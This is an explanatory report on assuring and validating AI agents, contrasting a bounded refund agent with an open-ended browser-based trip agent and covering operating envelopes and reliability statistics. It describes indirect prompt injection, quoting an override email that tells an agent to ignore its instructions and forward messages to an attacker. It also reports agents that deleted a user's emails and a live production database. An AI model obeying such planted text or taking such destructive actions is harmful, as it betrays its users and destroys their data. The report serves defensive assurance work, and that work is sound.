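# Assurance and validation of open-ended AI agents that act across services

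## Agents, services and what assurance means

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. People use agents to write code, answer customers, file expenses, shop and book travel. Much of this work uses services (websites, applications and programming interfaces) owned by someone other than the agent's developer. In engineering, assurance means justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, based on evidence and argument. Engineers have long assured systems whose inputs and surroundings they can describe in advance, such as railway signals and payment terminals. They can't do this for an agent that accepts any request and may visit any website, so it is much less clear what would justify confidence in it.

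### How an agent works

A language model on its own produces text. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from other software in two ways. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent interacts directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site. An agent can also adapt to incomplete instructions, whereas traditional programs need exact ones. That flexibility is useful, but it makes testing hard because nobody has fully specified the correct behaviour.

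A Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), breaks the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome, which informs its next plan. "Plan" here means output that people would associate with planning if a human produced it. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent.

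The harness is the software around the model that turns the model's outputs into actions and the results back into input. If the model requests a search for flights on a given date, the harness runs the search and adds the results to what the model reads next. Since actions pass through the harness, it can also block one or hold it until a person approves. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds two more parts: the tools, meaning the services and applications the model can use, and the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach. An agent with a well-trained model can still fail because of a carelessly built harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment, so testing the model alone doesn't support conclusions about the whole agent.

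In Anthropic's worked example, an agent files expenses from a business trip. It transcribes each photographed receipt, extracts the vendor and amount, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent faces a problem its plan did not cover. It may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then revise its plan and continue. Nobody scripted these steps, and the same request next month might lead to different ones.

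The variation can be large. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) describe a test they ran at a 2024 workshop of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy institute. They asked an agent to put a specific book on hold for collection at a specific public library, and it got both the title and the location wrong. In earlier trials, it had once chosen the correct title but the wrong location, and once made no mistakes. Agents have become far more capable since then, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues still describe the underlying models as sensitive to small changes of wording and prone to losing track of long tasks.

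### When the tool is a signed-in browser

An agent can do only what its tools allow. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) distinguishes tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something outside the agent. Tools also range from narrow, such as one that sends cryptocurrency through a single exchange, to general, such as control of a web browser, which lets an agent use almost any website.

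With a programming interface, the service publishes a list of operations and the developer chooses which ones the agent can use. The harness can then check what each call does, such as refunding $40 on a known order. In a browser, the agent acts through clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. The same click may enlarge a photograph or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer, and the page's owner can change the layout at any time. To block payments, the harness has to work out from the page which clicks would confirm one.

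An agent working in a logged-in browser session has the user's authority, because the site generally treats whatever arrives from that session as coming from the user. The agent can reach the inbox, the saved cards and the bank's transfer form, whether or not the task requires them. OpenAI says the agent mode of its Atlas browser views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, with the same context and data, and becomes a higher-value target for attackers as it becomes more useful. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, OpenAI recommends Atlas's logged-out mode for tasks that need no account, and considers the logged-in mode most appropriate for well-scoped actions on very trusted sites.

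Users' requests do not always take that form. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a user who asks the agent to go to their YouTube account and help download the latest episode of a podcast for a flight. The request contains no web address, so the model infers the destination, and with it the account it will act in.

Strangers write much of what a browsing agent reads, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which planted text makes the agent act against its user's wishes. This works because the model takes in the user's request and the contents of a page as one body of text, with no dependable boundary between instructions to follow and material to consider. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching an inbox meets an email that tells it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to the attacker. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security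 for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to all agentic browsers. The planted text can appear on a malicious site, in third-party content framed within another page, or in a user review. Attackers have more ways to reach an agent in a more open environment, and they can do more through an agent that has more tools. Anthropic concedes that its layered defences are no guarantee, and adds that the field lacks a rigorous, standardised way to compare how well different agents resist these attacks.

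### Two examples

Two invented agents make these differences easier to follow.

The refund agent works for one retailer, in a chat window on the retailer's site. It has five tools: find a customer, read an order, check a delivery, issue a refund, and hand the conversation to a member of staff. Under the written refund policy, customers have 30 days from delivery to request a refund, no refund may exceed the price paid, and staff must approve any refund above $200.

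The trip agent works for one person, who tells it, "get me to the conference within budget and tell my colleagues". It acts through a browser signed in to the user's email, calendar, airline, hotel and bank. The dates are probably in an email. The budget may be in another email or a travel policy, or the user may not have written it down. The cheapest fare is non-refundable, and the flight clashes with a meeting in the calendar. The hotel site offers members a lower rate and prompts the agent to enrol the user. The bank requires confirmation of the payment. Finally, the agent must work out who the colleagues are and what they need to know. A cheap flight that lands after the opening session would be within budget but still fail the user, and no document settles in advance whether the agent may enrol the user in the hotel's loyalty scheme.

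### Verification, validation and assurance

The refund agent is the easier of the two to reason about, and it serves to separate three terms that people often run together.

Verification checks a system against its specification. The retailer's engineers can confirm that the refund tool rejects any amount above the price paid, that a request on day 31 fails, and that a $250 refund waits for a member of staff. Each check has a definite answer because the policy defines the correct result.

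Validation means checking whether the system does what its users need in the conditions of its intended use. For this, the retailer has to look beyond the policy to its customers. Some write in Spanish, or received the item as a gift and have no order number, or describe a cracked screen as "it came weird". An agent could follow every line of the policy and still turn away people the retailer meant to pay. It would then pass verification but fail validation, perhaps because the policy itself is poor.

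Assurance concerns a claim and the grounds for believing it. The retailer might claim that, in English-language chats about orders under $200, with the current model and policy, the agent pays a forbidden refund in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. These conditions form the claim's operating envelope, and the claim doesn't apply outside it. The evidence would include the verification results, test conversations and an audit of real ones. The retailer also needs an argument that the test customers resemble the real ones, and a list of doubts, such as what happens once customers discover a phrase that gets them forbidden refunds. The claim needs to name the current model because a new one could change how the agent behaves. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that kept older models running beside newer ones because upgrades could break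 agents built around the old model's behaviour.

Usage varies between authors. Reid and colleagues reserve "assurance activity" for checking that an agent's controls work as intended, and use "evaluation" for establishing whether a system is fit for purpose, before deployment and throughout its life. Their "evaluation" is close to what this report calls validation.

Some verification is still possible for the trip agent. For example, an engineer can test whether the harness always stops for approval before the final payment page. Validation is harder because it requires the conditions of intended use, which are not known until the user makes a request. The claim "the trip agent does what its user wants" does not specify the conditions under which it should hold, and more testing will not define them.

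### How people deploy agents

Most agents that organisations run are like the refund agent. The best evidence on how teams build them comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. They kept the 86 of 306 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% run at most 10 steps before a human intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, and the model can choose how to proceed only within each step. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

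Teams also limit the damage a mistake can do. An agent that helps engineers with incidents has read-only access and writes bug reports for them to act on. Of the surveyed systems, 52% serve the organisation's own employees, who can catch errors early.

To judge whether an agent works, 74% of respondents rely on people to check its outputs. Pan and colleagues describe this as the primary method, but respondents could give several answers, and 52% reported using a language model as judge and 42% reported rule-based checks. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning no curated set of tasks with expected outputs, partly because feedback is slow. An error by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

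The 68% is based on 60 answers and the 74% on 31, and the respondents probably come disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. The interviews are stronger evidence because they explain the pattern. Reliability was the main difficulty, and teams dealt with it by restricting the agent, so their confidence comes largely from having given it a narrower job.

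The Gradient Institute's picture of mid-2026 is similar. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and identified two dominant patterns in industry. Inside organisations, agents help with productivity where a person can review the output or a program can check it, as with code. For customers, organisations use tightly scoped agents with strict guardrails to extract information from documents or resolve queries by following a handbook. Reid and colleagues could not yet say what viable uses exist for flexible, highly autonomous customer-facing agents. The consultations were few (Reid and colleagues thank ten people for them), so they show what some informed practitioners see but not how common these patterns are.

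A much larger dataset suggests the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half were for software engineering. These figures are rough because Anthropic's model Claude classified each call separately, and all the traffic came from one provider. They are also only limited reassurance about the trip agent, which exists to send messages and spend money, since Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Humans were also involved in a smaller share of calls on highly complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

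Newer surveys show adoption growing unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. A Deloitte survey of 501 US business leaders used a stricter measure and found that only 15% had scaled deployments of several coordinated agents; 70% named an inability to trust and govern agents as a barrier, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Trust may also be falling. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's own polling of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems on automated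 checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, though such a steep drop in one month may partly reflect who answered.

Agents increasingly use tools that take actions, as the trip agent does. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, mainly because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein infers use from downloads, which do not show that an agent ever called the tool.

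Consumers are ahead of companies in adopting open-ended agents. Reid and colleagues point to OpenClaw and Hermes, broad agents that pursue open-ended requests with a high degree of autonomy. Large vendors are also widening access. *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Google extended auto browse, the agent in its Chrome browser, from its most expensive subscriptions to the cheaper AI Plus tier in the United States and India. A company's risk and compliance staff can delay or refuse a deployment, but consumers approve their own. Consumer agents have also begun to act as "users" of businesses' customer-facing systems, so a refund agent may now be chatting with another agent instead of a person.

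## What makes an agent's task bounded or open-ended

A task is bounded if someone can state its inputs, permitted actions and conditions of success before the agent runs. An agent's use is open-ended if nobody can list beforehand the goals users will bring, the services the agent will visit or the actions it will need. The difference matters when someone has to approve an agent. Reid and colleagues explain that conventional risk management assesses each new activity before deployment and requires a full list of what it involves. No such list exists for a broad agent, and many agents never get past the experimental phase because assessors won't approve them. The usual remedy is to restrict the agent's actions until an ordinary risk assessment covers them, which also leaves the agent with fewer uses.

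*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) divides agents by the scope of their work. A general-purpose agent has broadly useful tools and helps with an open-ended set of tasks. The paper's examples include ChatGPT's agent mode and the coding agent Claude Code. A domain-specific agent has a fixed scope and only the tools for it, like an airline agent that can look up and refund tickets but cannot browse the internet or run code. This division is a reasonable start, but it puts a coding agent in an isolated test environment in the same class as an agent shopping with the user's saved card.

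Whether an agent's task is bounded or open-ended depends on six dimensions: how fully the user specifies the task, whether the plan is settled before the agent acts, which actions are available and what they do, who controls the content and services the agent encounters, whether anyone can check success, and whether actions are reversible. A task can be bounded on some of these and open-ended on others.

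### How fully the user specifies the task

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, sorts requests by how much they leave to be decided by content the agent reads during the task. A fully specified request names the action and all its parameters, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street, Springfield, IL 62701." A "param-open" request names the action, but the agent has to find at least one parameter elsewhere. For example, if the user writes "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt", the amount and the payee are in the file. An "action-open" request leaves the action itself to the content, as in "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list", followed by a web address.

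When a user leaves out details, the agent takes them from the content it reads, so whoever writes that content can decide them. An attacker could choose the payee by editing a bill, or choose the agent's actions by editing a to-do list, without writing anything that looks like an attack. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often on action-open tasks. They consider the two looser levels typical of real use, since people delegate details instead of spelling out every argument.

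These levels cover only the decisions that users leave to the content an agent reads. "Get me to the conference within budget and tell my colleagues" leaves many details to emails and web pages, but it also requires choices that the agent can't look up in any document, such as whether a cheaper fare is worth a 5 a.m. start. The request would therefore be open-ended even if every page the agent read were trustworthy.

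### Whether the plan is settled before the agent acts

A developer could write out the steps for the address change in advance. The plan for the bill can also be written in advance, but with blanks for the payee and amount, which the agent fills in after opening the file. For the to-do list, nobody can write a plan until the agent has read the list. This limits security tools that derive a permitted set or sequence of tool calls from the user's request and block the rest. Ma and colleagues report that on many action-open tasks, the permitted calls include only tools that read, so the agent may open the to-do list but may not carry out the tasks on it.

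A precise request can still need an improvised plan. To change an address on an unfamiliar website, the agent may have to find the settings page, dismiss a cookie notice and fetch a confirmation code from the user's email. Conversely, the insurance-approval agent that Pan and colleagues described goes through the same stages however messy the case is. An improvised plan is harder to test because each possible route takes the agent through pages that other routes miss.

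Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of approving each plan instead of approving the agent once. This would help with the address change, but less with the trip, where the plan depends on fares and emails the agent has not yet seen when it asks for approval.

### Which actions are available and what they do

What an agent can do depends more on what each tool allows than on how many tools it has. A tool that refunds a known order, up to the price paid, has few possible effects. An email tool can send any text to any address, and a browser allows even more.

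When the list of an agent's possible effects is short, developers can write rules that a program can check. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found only five that stated checkable rules applying across an agent's tasks. One such rule is that an airline agent cannot help if the customer has already flown part of the booking. All five benchmarks tested domain-specific agents, although 55 of the 80 concerned general-purpose ones. For an agent working on arbitrary web pages, they found a rule tied to one task, which required the agent to ask permission before clicking the "Create group" button. This rule makes sense on GitLab, a site for hosting code, but is useless on a shopping site. Having a rule for every request would require either a model to write it, which would bring back the unreliability the rule was meant to remove, or users to state it formally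 each time, which Hong and colleagues consider impractical.

The review records whether benchmark designers wrote such rules, so it is indirect evidence of whether they could have. A narrow scope is not enough to ensure that these rules exist, since 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks had none either.

The list of actions can also grow during a run. Reid and colleagues describe agents that open new channels, reach external infrastructure or follow references supplied by the other party, and so act in ways that no one governed at design time. An agent that can install tools from a public directory can do anything that the tools listed there at the time allow.

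### Who controls the content and services

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and the medium they communicate through, so it can apply every control itself. This holds even if a vendor runs the model, since the organisation and the vendor are then jointly deploying one agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, set either by agreement among themselves or by a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each organisation controls its own agents, while the shared framework controls what passes between them through contract terms and infrastructure such as common message formats and identity systems. In an open environment, no authority covers everyone. An organisation can restrict its own agent and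 treat all others as untrusted, and voluntary standards bind only those who adopt them. No party can apply some controls, such as shutting down a population of agents that has begun copying itself across the internet.

Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to failures that arise between two or more agents. They do not extend the tiers to one agent that uses many services, which would mean treating each service as the other agent. Most of the reasoning still applies, because a tier depends on who can impose rules on the other side, whether that is a website or an agent. But a single run can then cross all three tiers. When the trip agent reads notes that the user wrote and stored, the user controls both ends. On the airline's site, terms of use bind the user and the airline, which also runs the login and the payment page. A stranger's hotel review is not covered by any shared rules that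 the user could rely on. Since the interaction with the least control decides the tier, the trip agent belongs in the open environment.

The company that runs a service also doesn't necessarily control its content. A reputable company may run the user's email, but anyone can write to the inbox. Ma and colleagues therefore trust the user, the model and the software around it, but distrust whatever the tools return. This division doesn't suit the refund agent, because its user is a customer who may want a refund the policy forbids. The retailer has to treat the customer's messages as untrusted too.

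### Whether anyone can check success

Agents' work is relatively easy to validate in software. Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' progress in programming to the fact that programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. By contrast, a qualified practitioner must assess legal work. Long-range planning is also hard to validate because there is no known best plan to compare with, and early errors compound.

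Even narrow tasks can lack a stable definition of success. Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rules of domain-specific benchmarks that did not state them, but gave up because the tasks conflicted too often. In one benchmark for agents that manage customer records, one task required the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead was qualified, while another required it to answer an almost identical question. Designers also disagree about how literally an agent should follow instructions. In one benchmark, following instructions rigidly and ignoring what the user implied counts as unsafe, but Hong and colleagues think literal obedience may be preferable when an agent is updating medical records.

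Often a program can check only part of a task. For a conference trip, given the figures, it can compare the cost with the budget and the arrival time with the start of the opening session, but only the user can judge whether the right colleagues heard what they needed to know.

### Whether actions are reversible

An organisation can restore its own systems from checkpoints, but Reid and colleagues point out that it cannot do this for actions that affect other organisations. Once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation or sent it data, reversing that requires the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the law, all of which are slow compared with an agent. Owning the system does not guarantee that an action can be reversed either. Reid and colleagues mention an OpenClaw agent that deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director as she watched, and a Replit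 coding agent that deleted a live production database.

Reversibility determines how much harm a mistake on the other dimensions does. If every action is reversible, the owner can let the agent try, inspect the result and roll it back, which makes a vague request or an improvised plan much easier to accept. But reversibility doesn't help anyone state a task beforehand, so strictly it is not part of what makes a task bounded.

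### Scoring the two examples

The refund agent is closer to bounded on every dimension, but it is not fully bounded on all of them.

| Dimension | Refund agent | Trip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Mostly bounded: the customer asks for a refund, and the order record supplies the amount. Some messages are vague. | Open: the user states a goal and leaves the actions to the agent and to what it reads. |
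| Plan | Bounded: find the customer, read the order, check the delivery, then refund or hand over. | Open: each step depends on emails, fares and calendar clashes found on the way. |
| Actions and effects | Bounded: five tools, no refund above the price paid, and staff approval above $200. | Open: anything a signed-in browser can do, including payments and messages. |
| Control of content and services | Partly bounded: the retailer runs the tools and records, but customers or their agents write the messages. | Open: airlines, hotels and the bank run the services, and strangers write some of the content. |
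| Success check | Mostly bounded: the policy decides whether a refund was allowed. Whether the customer got a fair hearing needs a person. | Partly open: a program can check cost and arrival time, but the user must judge the rest. |
| Reversibility | Partly bounded: recovering a paid refund is awkward, but the loss is capped. | Mostly open: the user can delete a calendar entry but cannot unsend an email or return a non-refundable fare. |

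A tight limit on one dimension can make up for a loose limit on another. Customers can type anything to the refund agent, but it can call only five tools, and the refund tool enforces the price cap. The trip agent has no comparably tight limit on any dimension.

### Operating envelopes and automated driving

A claim about an agent is meant to hold within the agent's operating envelope, meaning the stated tasks, services, permissions and users. Engineers of self-driving vehicles use a similar idea, the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows the standards body SAE in defining it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These include geography, time of day, the environment, and the traffic or type of road. Under University of York guidance, the developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within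 these conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If the developer cannot show enough safety, they may need to narrow the conditions.

Regulators now rely on this approach. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their systems match the safety of a "competent and careful human driver", using simulation, closed-track tests and real-world validation across the whole domain.

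In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that evaluating the risks of general models is intractable without a stated domain because they have too many applications. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf's version of the domain covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that can lead to harm, legally protected characteristics and the assets at stake. A model that serves many fields needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

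A later position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), adds permission to the domain. Its example is a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it at certain hours. Similarly, the trip agent can enrol its user in a hotel's loyalty scheme, and a useful envelope would specify whether it is allowed to.

The comparison works well for the refund agent because the retailer can state its envelope and its safe state is a handover to staff. It fails for an open-ended agent, mainly because driving is a fixed task. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes how, under the UN rules, the system performs the tactical and operational functions of driving. Choosing the destination and planning the route fall outside the regulated task, according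 to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The trip agent does the equivalent of both, since it decides which sites to visit and what would count as arriving. Even level 5, the highest level of driving automation, keeps the task fixed. Its "unlimited" domain, in the standard summarised in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, means only that the car can drive everywhere.

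Operating conditions are also easier to describe for roads than for websites. The same standard sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of driving conditions. Nothing comparable covers the web, where owners redesign pages and some people who write page content want the agent to fail. Experts usually define operating domains by hand, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) acknowledges that this becomes harder as systems grow more complex. It proposes deriving the domain from operating data instead. A developer could try the same with an agent's logs, but the logs would record what past users asked for, and the next user may want something new.

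Finally, an agent may not detect that it has left its envelope. A vehicle can detect nightfall or the edge of a mapped area, but an agent may be unable to tell a planted email from an ordinary one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* notes that operating outside the envelope invalidates every guarantee that depends on it. Even if the agent detects the problem, stopping may not be safe. If the trip agent halts after buying a non-refundable flight but before finding a room, the user has a flight but nowhere to stay.

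### Hard cases

A developer asks a coding agent to make a program run twice as fast in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection. This task is bounded, even though the agent can choose its own steps and run any command, and Hong and colleagues would class it as general-purpose. The inputs are the files in the sandbox, the permitted actions are those the sandbox allows, and a test suite and a timer determine success. If the agent wrecks the program, the developer discards the sandbox and starts again. Whether the task is bounded depends on the isolation and the tests. If the agent may download packages, it takes in content written by strangers, and if the tests don't cover a feature that customers use, a fast but broken program will pass. A request for "an app people will love" would be open-ended even in the same sandbox, because no test there could determine whether the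 agent had succeeded.

Even an agent confined to one inbox and a handful of tools can have an open-ended task, depending on what it is asked to do and what the tools allow. Strangers can write to the inbox, so its content is as open as the web's. If the agent may only label messages and draft replies, its owner can list the possible effects, and the worst a hostile email can do directly is cause a wrong label or a bad draft. If the agent may also send mail, a hostile email can influence both the recipient and the text, so the list of possible effects is much longer. If the user asks the agent to "deal with whatever people need", strangers in effect set its tasks, which makes the use open-ended.

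In a third case, a company gives its staff an agent with a general browser. It requires staff to use a company login, records every action and has a usage policy. An employee asks the agent to find a cheaper packaging supplier and get quotes. The company can't tell in advance from these controls which sites the agent will visit, what it will disclose about order volumes, or whether a supplier will treat its message as an offer. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place such systems under singular governance when a supplier or customer has an agent at the other end. One of their examples of an agent in an open environment is Microsoft Scout, a personal agent built on OpenClaw's technology and sold with enterprise security and administrative controls.

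An agent's task can be bounded whether or not an enterprise owns the agent and answers for it, because "bounded" describes what the agent is asked to do and with what means. A consumer's agent that only adjusts the heating at home is bounded, for example. A company can also run a bounded agent that deals with unknown counterparties. For this, Reid and colleagues recommend limited tools, narrow goals and standard procedures. Their example is a shop assistant that helps customers choose from a product catalogue, even when a customer's own agent asks the questions. Enterprise ownership does make a task easier to bound, because someone has the authority to remove tools, write rules and keep backups. The company with the general browser has that authority but has not used it to limit which sites the agent can visit or what it can send.

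## How bounded tasks are validated by measurement

In classical engineering, a system's reliability is how likely it is to do its job for a set length of time, in stated conditions, without failing. To estimate it, engineers need a definition of failure, a description of the demands the system will face, and limits on the conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that all three are still ill-defined for AI agents. But a retailer can supply them for its refund agent. Its policy defines which refunds are forbidden, its chat logs show what customers ask for, and the retailer can specify which model, language and order sizes the estimate covers. It can then test the agent on a sample of cases and count the failures.

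### Writing the policy as rules

The retailer first rewrites its policy as conditions that a program can check. The 30-day limit becomes the condition that, if the agent issued a refund, the customer requested it no more than 30 days after delivery. The approval rule becomes a condition on the order of events, requiring a record of staff approval before any refund above $200.

These rules only forbid things, so an agent that turned every customer away would satisfy them all. The retailer therefore also needs rules about what the agent must do for customers. For example, if an eligible customer asks for a refund, the agent must either give the refund or hand the customer over to staff before the conversation ends.

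Writing the rules exposes gaps in the policy, which may not say whether "price paid" includes a voucher, or whether two $150 refunds on one order need approval. Someone has to settle these questions before testing starts, or nobody can tell whether the agent was right.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. Its designers extracted 55 obligations from regulations and condensed them into 53 "rule cards", which have a useful format. Each card cites the source of the obligation and states when it applies, what the agent must do, what evidence would appear in the conversation record, and how to grade that evidence. A program can grade cards about the order of events or the use of tools, but a person or another language model must judge cards about language, such as a ban on misleading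 promises. The refund agent would need at least one such language card, to stop it from promising money that staff have not yet approved.

### Drawing cases from real traffic

The retailer should take its test cases from a random sample of recent conversations, since cases that its engineers invent will reflect what they already expect. If conversations about gifts or in Spanish are rare, it can sample more of them and then weight the results to match their real share. It should also keep some cases out of development, because once engineers have adjusted the agent's instructions until it passes a case, that case is poor evidence of how the agent will handle new ones.

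Testers turn each old conversation between a customer and a member of staff into a test case that specifies what the customer wants and knows, what the order records contain at the start, and what they should contain at the end. A language model then plays the customer, because the original customer's later messages replied to what the member of staff wrote, and the agent may write something else.

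*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind that many later studies use. It covers an airline and an online shop. Each task gives a simulated customer an identity and a goal, such as a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle that leaves after 11 a.m. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, but it has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. After the conversation, a program compares the database with a stored copy of the correct result, so the agent can phrase its messages however it likes and no person has to grade them.

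### Checking the end state and the steps

For the refund agent, comparing the records would catch a refund of the wrong amount, a refund on day 31 or a missing refund, but not an error that leaves no trace in the records. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database correct.

The retailer therefore needs to keep a trace of each test, meaning every message, tool call and result in order, and check that trace against its rules as well. If a language model judges whether the agent followed some of the rules, the retailer needs to test that model too. It can compare the model's judgments with staff grades on a sample of the same traces to see how often the model misses a violation or reports one that did not happen.

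### Repeating runs

The same agent can handle the same case correctly once and wrongly the next time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent runs of the same task. Testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With seven successes in eight runs and k = 4, that is 35 of 70 groups, or 50%.

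The fraction is an unbiased estimate of the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p, every run in a given group of k succeeds with probability p^k, so the expected share of groups in which every run succeeds is also p^k. Raising the observed success rate to the power of k gives 59% in the example and is too high on average. Calculating the fraction requires at least k runs of each task.

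Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. For any agent with average success rate a, pass^k lies between a^k, when the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, and a, when it either always passes or always fails each task.

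The steady agent is easier for the retailer to manage. If it always mishandles gift returns, engineers will notice and can fix the problem or have staff handle those returns. The erratic agent can go wrong on any case, so the retailer can't single out a group of cases for staff to handle. A customer returning a gift might still prefer the erratic agent, because asking again will usually work.

Programmers often report pass@k instead, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense for code when a test suite can identify the attempt that works, but it is misleading for refunds because the first attempt already pays the money. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, reports pass^3 divided by the single-run success rate. This ratio would be 0.81 for the erratic agent and 1 for the steady one.

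### Intervals and clean records

Suppose the refund agent handles 285 of 300 sampled cases correctly, a success rate of 95%. Another 300 cases would give a slightly different rate. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate this uncertainty for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. A smaller sample gives a wider interval. In CXBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 25 of 120 tasks, or 21%, with an interval of about 15% to 29%.

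If the retailer runs each of the 300 cases five times, it should average the runs of each case and treat that average as one observation, because the 1,500 runs are not independent. The repeats measure how much the agent varies on these cases, but they can't show how it handles gifts if the sample contains none.

Forbidden refunds need a different calculation, because the retailer hopes to see none at all. Suppose each conversation has the same probability p of ending in one. The probability of n conversations without any is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, since a clean record would be even less likely at any higher failure rate:

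(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 conversations without a forbidden refund, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To support its claim of fewer than one in a thousand, the retailer needs about 3,000 conversations without one, and claiming a lower rate would take proportionally more. If one forbidden refund occurs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of conversations, so the retailer would have had to plan for about 4,700 conversations to support the same claim.

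A retailer can afford to test an agent on 3,000 conversations. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many agents on public benchmarks, reports that one run through 50 τ-bench airline tasks cost $180.49 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and $17.85 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At those prices, 3,000 conversations would cost about $10,800 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $1,100 with GPT-4.1.

The bound assumes that the test conversations are independent and drawn from the same mix as the retailer's real traffic. It also assumes that the success check catches every forbidden refund. If the check catches only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so a check that misses half of them doubles the bound. The retailer must use the same agent it tested, fix the number of tests in advance, and count every result. If engineers repair the agent after a failure, the count of tests starts again from zero.

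These assumptions are least likely to hold for fraud, because last month's chats cannot include a trick that one customer discovers next month and others copy. The bound applies only to ordinary traffic, so the retailer still relies on hard limits in the refund tool to contain deliberate abuse.

### Setting a release threshold

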